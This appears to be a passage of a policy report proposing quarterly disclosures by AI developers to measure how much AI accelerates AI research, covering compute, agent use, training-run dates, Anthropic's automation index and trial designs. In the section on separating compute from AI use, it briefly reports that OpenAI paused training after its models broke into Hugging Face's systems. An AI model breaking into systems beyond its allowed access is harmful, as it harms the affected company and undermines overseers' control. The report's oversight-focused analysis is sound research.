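Companies would report spending in four categories: compute, pay for the staff counted above, data, and everything else. The first two determine the weight of compute in the research-effort model. Dividing compute spending by chip-hours gives the price of compute, which researchers need for the price index that Cunningham and colleagues could not find. Suppose a company spends $2 billion on 1 billion chip-hours in one quarter and $2.4 billion on 1.5 billion in the next. Its spending rose by 20%, but the quantity of compute rose by 50% because the price fell from $2 to $1.60 per chip-hour.

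The form would need accounting rules for chips and for shares paid to staff. A company that rents chips records the rent, while one that owns them records depreciation, so owners should also estimate what their chips would have cost to rent. AI companies pay staff partly in shares, whose value can change quickly. Valuing shares on the day the company grants them would stop a rising share price from looking like a larger research effort.

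### AI use in research

The developer would report how many tokens each of its models read and wrote for research and engineering staff. It would also report agent-hours, the combined running time of all agents. Both figures are necessary because each is misleading alone. A better model may need fewer tokens for the same job, and an agent may spend hours waiting for an experiment to finish.

Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, according to Mint. If that number held all month, the agents ran for about 22 million hours, roughly what 130,000 full-time employees work in a month. That does not mean the agents did the work of 130,000 people, so a study should not add agent-hours to staff hours.

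Agent-hours can also rise because people change their habits. Anthropic found that its longest Claude Code sessions grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. The growth was smooth across model releases, so better models were probably not the only cause.

For the breakdown by task, a regulator could start from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O*NET is the US database of occupations and the tasks they involve, but its entries for computer scientists are too vague for this purpose. Epoch AI lists over sixty tasks in six categories, some as specific as watching a training run for faults. It suggests that companies could classify their internal usage logs by task.

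Any such task list will go out of date. Epoch AI points out that AI systems may not need to write memos for each other, and that new tasks may appear. When shops stop selling a product, statistical agencies that compile price indices collect prices for both the old and new products for a while and then link the two series. A developer could likewise report under both the old and new task lists for four quarters after a change.

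Companies might also manipulate the figures. A company that wanted to impress investors could let its agents run longer than necessary, and Chan and colleagues worry that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention. The regulator could check the token count against the compute breakdown, since the number of tokens multiplied by the compute needed per token should roughly equal the compute reported for internal AI use. To hide half its tokens, a company would also have to report the chip-hours they used under another category.

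The return leaves out staff estimates of their own productivity. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites its earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to surveys that ask for such estimates.

### Dates of major runs

Developers would report the start and end dates of every training run above 10^25 operations, the compute it used and the model it started from. This would include abandoned runs and runs for unreleased models. The end dates would let researchers measure progress from when a company finished training a model rather than when it chose to release it.

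A study that relied on released models would miss those kept for internal use only. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes one such model, which is "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Reporting would take developers little time, because they plan large runs well in advance. But competitors could use the start date of a current run to estimate when the next model will come out, and thieves could use it to work out when to look for the model's weights. Developers should therefore report runs only after they end, and leave out their location.

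### Compute for a fixed level of performance

A regulator would choose a level of performance, and each developer would report the least training compute it would now need to reach that level. A fall in this figure from one year to the next would show how much the developer's algorithmic efficiency had improved.

This is the most expensive item because a developer may have to train models it has no other use for. Chan and colleagues suggest concentrating on post-training, which is cheaper to repeat, and accept that estimates from existing runs would still be informative. A sensible compromise would be to run a full test in one quarter each year and report estimates from existing runs in the other three.

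Testing small models would also save money, but the results may not hold at larger scale. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which transformers, the design behind today's language models, were 6.3 times as efficient as LSTMs, an older design, at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. A developer that tested only at the smaller scale would have missed most of the gain at the larger one, so the regulator should set at least two levels of performance. It should also keep the test questions secret, because a developer could otherwise train its models on them and appear more efficient.

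Even a perfectly accurate figure would not measure all progress. The compute needed to score 50% on a test could fall sharply while the best score stayed at 75%, so researchers would still need independent tests of each company's strongest models.

### Figures for past years

A return that began in 2027 would start too late, because M, the multiplier from AI assistance, is measured relative to its level in the first year of data. If M was 1 in 2023, 2 in 2026 and 2.5 in 2027, a study whose data began in 2026 would report 1.25 for 2027, as if AI had made researchers only 25% more productive.

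Researchers also need data from a period when AI gave little help, to compare progress with and without it. By August 2026, according to Mint, AI was at least collaborating on more than 90% of Anthropic's research and development work, so researchers cannot make that comparison with new data alone.

The first return should therefore include figures for each year from 2022, or from the company's founding if that was later. Staff and spending figures would come from payroll and accounts. Chip-hours could come from old job logs, although someone would have to judge which runs had been experiments. Developers that kept their old models could test them again. Records of AI use would be the hardest to recover, but gaps matter least for years when developers used little AI.

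Reporting figures from past years would be a large task, but companies would do it only once, and competitors would gain little from data that old. A legislature could also order companies to preserve the records now, before it agrees on a reporting form, because storage is cheap and the baseline can't be recovered once a company deletes its old job logs.

### Existing proposals

Most current proposals aim to make AI research safer rather than to explain its speed, and they cover only parts of the return. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) focuses on models that companies use for their own research, training data and infrastructure. It includes models that customers can also use, whereas earlier definitions covered only models reserved for the developer. The wider definition suits attribution studies better, because a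 released model can speed up research just as much as an unreleased one.

The paper, by four authors from the training programme MATS Research in Berkeley, lists questions about capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. Answers to several would help an attribution study. Developers would report which tasks the models perform, how long they work without human direction, from seconds to days, what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and what share of internal inference runs on these models.

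That share could stay the same while the total grew tenfold, so the return would still have to include the amount. Charnock and colleagues also prioritize four disclosures because they offer large benefits and place little burden on companies. None of the four concerns compute, so a regulator that adopted only these would omit the question most useful for attribution.

They recommend a report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. They prefer a separate periodic report to a section in a system card because research not tied to a particular release might otherwise go unreported. The safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice currently ties such information to individual models. It requires signatories to describe a model's use in developing other models but doesn't specify any measurements.

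Apart from the risk to trade secrets, Charnock and colleagues object that if one company publicly revealed it had moved a lot of compute to internal AI use, its competitors might feel compelled to do the same. They suggest publishing only summaries or normalised figures and giving the details to regulators or outside evaluators. Normalised figures, like a growth index, would still show a sudden rise.

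They expect most of the reporting burden to fall in the first year, when a company sets up its records, but they did not analyse the time or money involved. BIS estimated that its proposed reports would take each company about 330 hours a year. A return with six items could easily take more, though this would still be a small burden for a company that spends billions on research.

Chan, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, and colleagues go further by proposing 14 metrics, including most of those in the return. They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps with industry-wide totals, and their candidates for it include compute use and compute's share of research spending. They warn that most of the metrics record automation that has already happened. A company might also automate nearly every task but still wait for humans to choose the research direction. If AI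 then took over that last task, progress could accelerate sharply while the metrics barely changed.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) makes a different criticism of such metrics, which is that nobody has said what values should trigger action. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress attributable to AI, but the company has set none for the usage figures it publishes. An attribution study could connect the two by estimating how much a given rise in AI use speeds up progress.

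Legislators may need that connection soon. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a law with "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Officials could not enforce such a limit without an agreed way to measure speed. California's expert group had already recommended "evidence-generating policy" because the evidence then available was too limited for many decisions (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*).

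### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic argued in June 2026 that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside companies. In September it published its R&D Automation Index, the most detailed voluntary disclosure of such evidence so far.

The index uses Epoch AI's automation scale, which runs from 0 to 5. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general request while a human supervises. At level 5 it works with little or no human involvement. Anthropic rated its work using internal records such as Slack messages. Claude led under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. It did not reach level 5 in any of the areas measured.

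The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months probably reflects a real change, but its size depends on how the scale works. If AI's contribution to ten equal tasks rose slightly, from just below the boundary of level 4 to just above it, the index would jump from 0% to 100%. Publishing the share of work at every level would reduce this problem. It is also unclear how Anthropic weights the tasks. If Claude leads a quarter of the tasks but those tasks are all short, they could take up a much smaller share of researchers' time.

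Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. It acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A newer Claude might rate the same record more generously than an older one, and agents may leave fuller written records than people do. Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective" even when humans make them.

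Anthropic could test for such bias by having one fixed model rate the February and August records together, and by asking people to rate a random sample without seeing the model's answer. Outsiders could do this checking. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the company plans to let independent evaluators verify key metrics. Ghaffary adds in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the evaluators will have access comparable to employees'. Amodei wrote in November that this work had begun.

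Even a perfectly accurate index would not measure a speed-up. Suppose that the 26% refers to working time, and that Claude made this work instantaneous but left everything else unchanged. Research would become 1 / (1 − 0.26), or 1.35 times as fast. If a further 64% of the work also became 1.5 times as fast, the total speed-up would be:

1 / (0.64 / 1.5 + 0.10) ≈ 1.9

The index would be 26% in both cases. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which states that the parts of a process that do not get faster limit the speed of the whole. Human review also became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

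The index is still a useful start. Anthropic plans to keep publishing it, and other companies could adopt the same scale. Researchers could use it to cross-check M.

### Why disclosure alone may not be enough

With complete returns, researchers could calculate M from the research-effort model, but the result would depend on the model's assumptions. To test those assumptions, they would need to estimate the effects of compute and AI use from the data, usually with a regression. A regression compares many observations to estimate how much each factor contributes to an outcome when the others stay the same.

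Five developers reporting for eight quarters would give only 40 observations. The larger problem is that compute and AI use tend to rise together. Companies buy more chips and use AI more every quarter, and the AI runs on the chips. If the two always rose in step, no amount of data could separate their effects.

Correlation measures how closely two series move together, with 1 meaning perfectly in step. A standard error measures how far an estimate is likely to miss the true value by chance. If compute and AI use have a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of each one's separate effect grows by a factor of:

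1 / √(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 3.2

Suppose a 1% rise in AI use truly makes progress 0.3% faster, and the standard error would be 0.1 without correlation. The 95% confidence interval would typically run from about 0.1 to 0.5, so researchers could be fairly sure that AI had helped. With a correlation of 0.95, the interval would run from about −0.3 to 0.9, so the data would be consistent with a benefit three times the true one or with AI slowing research down.

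Precision improves only with the square root of the number of observations, so researchers would need about ten times as many (3.2²), or roughly 410, to make up for the correlation. Five developers would take more than 20 years to produce that many.

The combined effect of compute and AI use is much easier to estimate. If the two vary by similar amounts, the correlation between them reduces the standard error of the combined effect by about 28%. Researchers could therefore find strong evidence that compute and AI use together had doubled the rate of progress, and still be unable to say how much each had contributed.

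The 40 observations would hold less information than 40 independent ones. A company may finish only two or three major models a year, so its progress in most quarters is an estimate between two real measurements. Companies also copy each other's ideas. A careful study would allow for permanent differences between the five companies and for changes that affect all of them in the same quarter. It would therefore have to estimate 14 numbers from the 40 observations, including the two effects of interest.

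Staff also use AI more when models improve, so AI use and progress would correlate even if AI did nothing for research. Timing may help show which caused which, since a cause has to come before its effect. But nobody knows whether an experiment takes one quarter or four to improve a model, and a researcher who tries every possible delay will probably find one that fits by chance.

### Separating compute from AI use

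Researchers need cases where AI use changes but compute does not, or the reverse. Companies create some of these when they give a new tool to different teams at different times. Suppose two groups of teams each finish 20 experiments a month. One group gets a new coding agent in January and reaches 28 experiments a month by March. The other does not get it until April and reaches 22 by March. The second group shows what would have happened without the agent, so the agent's estimated effect is 6 experiments a month.

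This comparison fails if the company gives the tool first to the teams that were already improving fastest. It understates the benefit if early users share better code with everyone else. Researchers would need to know who received each tool, when, and why. The quarterly return could include the dates on which a company gave each new model to its staff, which would add almost no work.

Pauses in training provide another kind of variation. Ghaffary reports that OpenAI paused some training after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers can often keep using their coding assistants during a training pause, so training compute falls while AI use may not. A pause in the use of agents would be even more informative for attribution, because it would remove AI assistance while chips and staff remain.

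Pauses are usually short, however. A two-week pause takes up only about 15% of a quarter, and the company may move the idle chips to experiments. OpenAI's pause also followed a serious incident, when some of its researchers had probably turned to security work. Weekly records from around the time of a pause would be far more useful than a quarterly total. If a law imposed speed limits on AI research that took effect at different times for different companies, researchers could use those dates as well.

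Randomised trials give the clearest answer because the researcher decides who receives the AI. In a small trial called Project Fetch, Anthropic randomly assigned employees to teams with or without Claude and asked them to program a robot dog to retrieve a ball. It later had a newer Claude model attempt some of the tasks alone. The same design would work for AI research tasks. Chan and colleagues recommend comparing people alone, AI alone, and the two together.

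Suppose a company runs a trial on individual tasks, and task times typically vary by a factor of two above or below the average. By a standard rule of thumb, it would need about 230 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% speed-up, and about 16 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a doubling of speed. A large developer could complete either trial within weeks.

But faster tasks do not always produce faster progress, for the same reason that faster coding left Anthropic waiting for reviewers. A company could get closer to the real question by randomising whole teams for several months and varying compute at the same time:

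| | Usual AI access | Extra AI access |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual compute** | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| **Extra compute** | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Random assignment would remove the correlation between compute and AI use, so the 3.2-fold penalty would disappear. Comparing group 4 with the others would show whether extra AI is worth more when a team has extra chips. That would be direct evidence on the elasticity of substitution, for which Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from company data.

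Companies would lose less from a trial that gives some teams extra resources than from one that takes AI away from teams. They could also learn whether to spend their next billion dollars on chips or agents, which gives them a commercial reason to run the trial. The same reason would make them reluctant to publish the result, so a regulator might have to request it with the quarterly return. The regulator would also need the trial's plan in advance, because a company that ran several trials could otherwise report only the one with the results it preferred.
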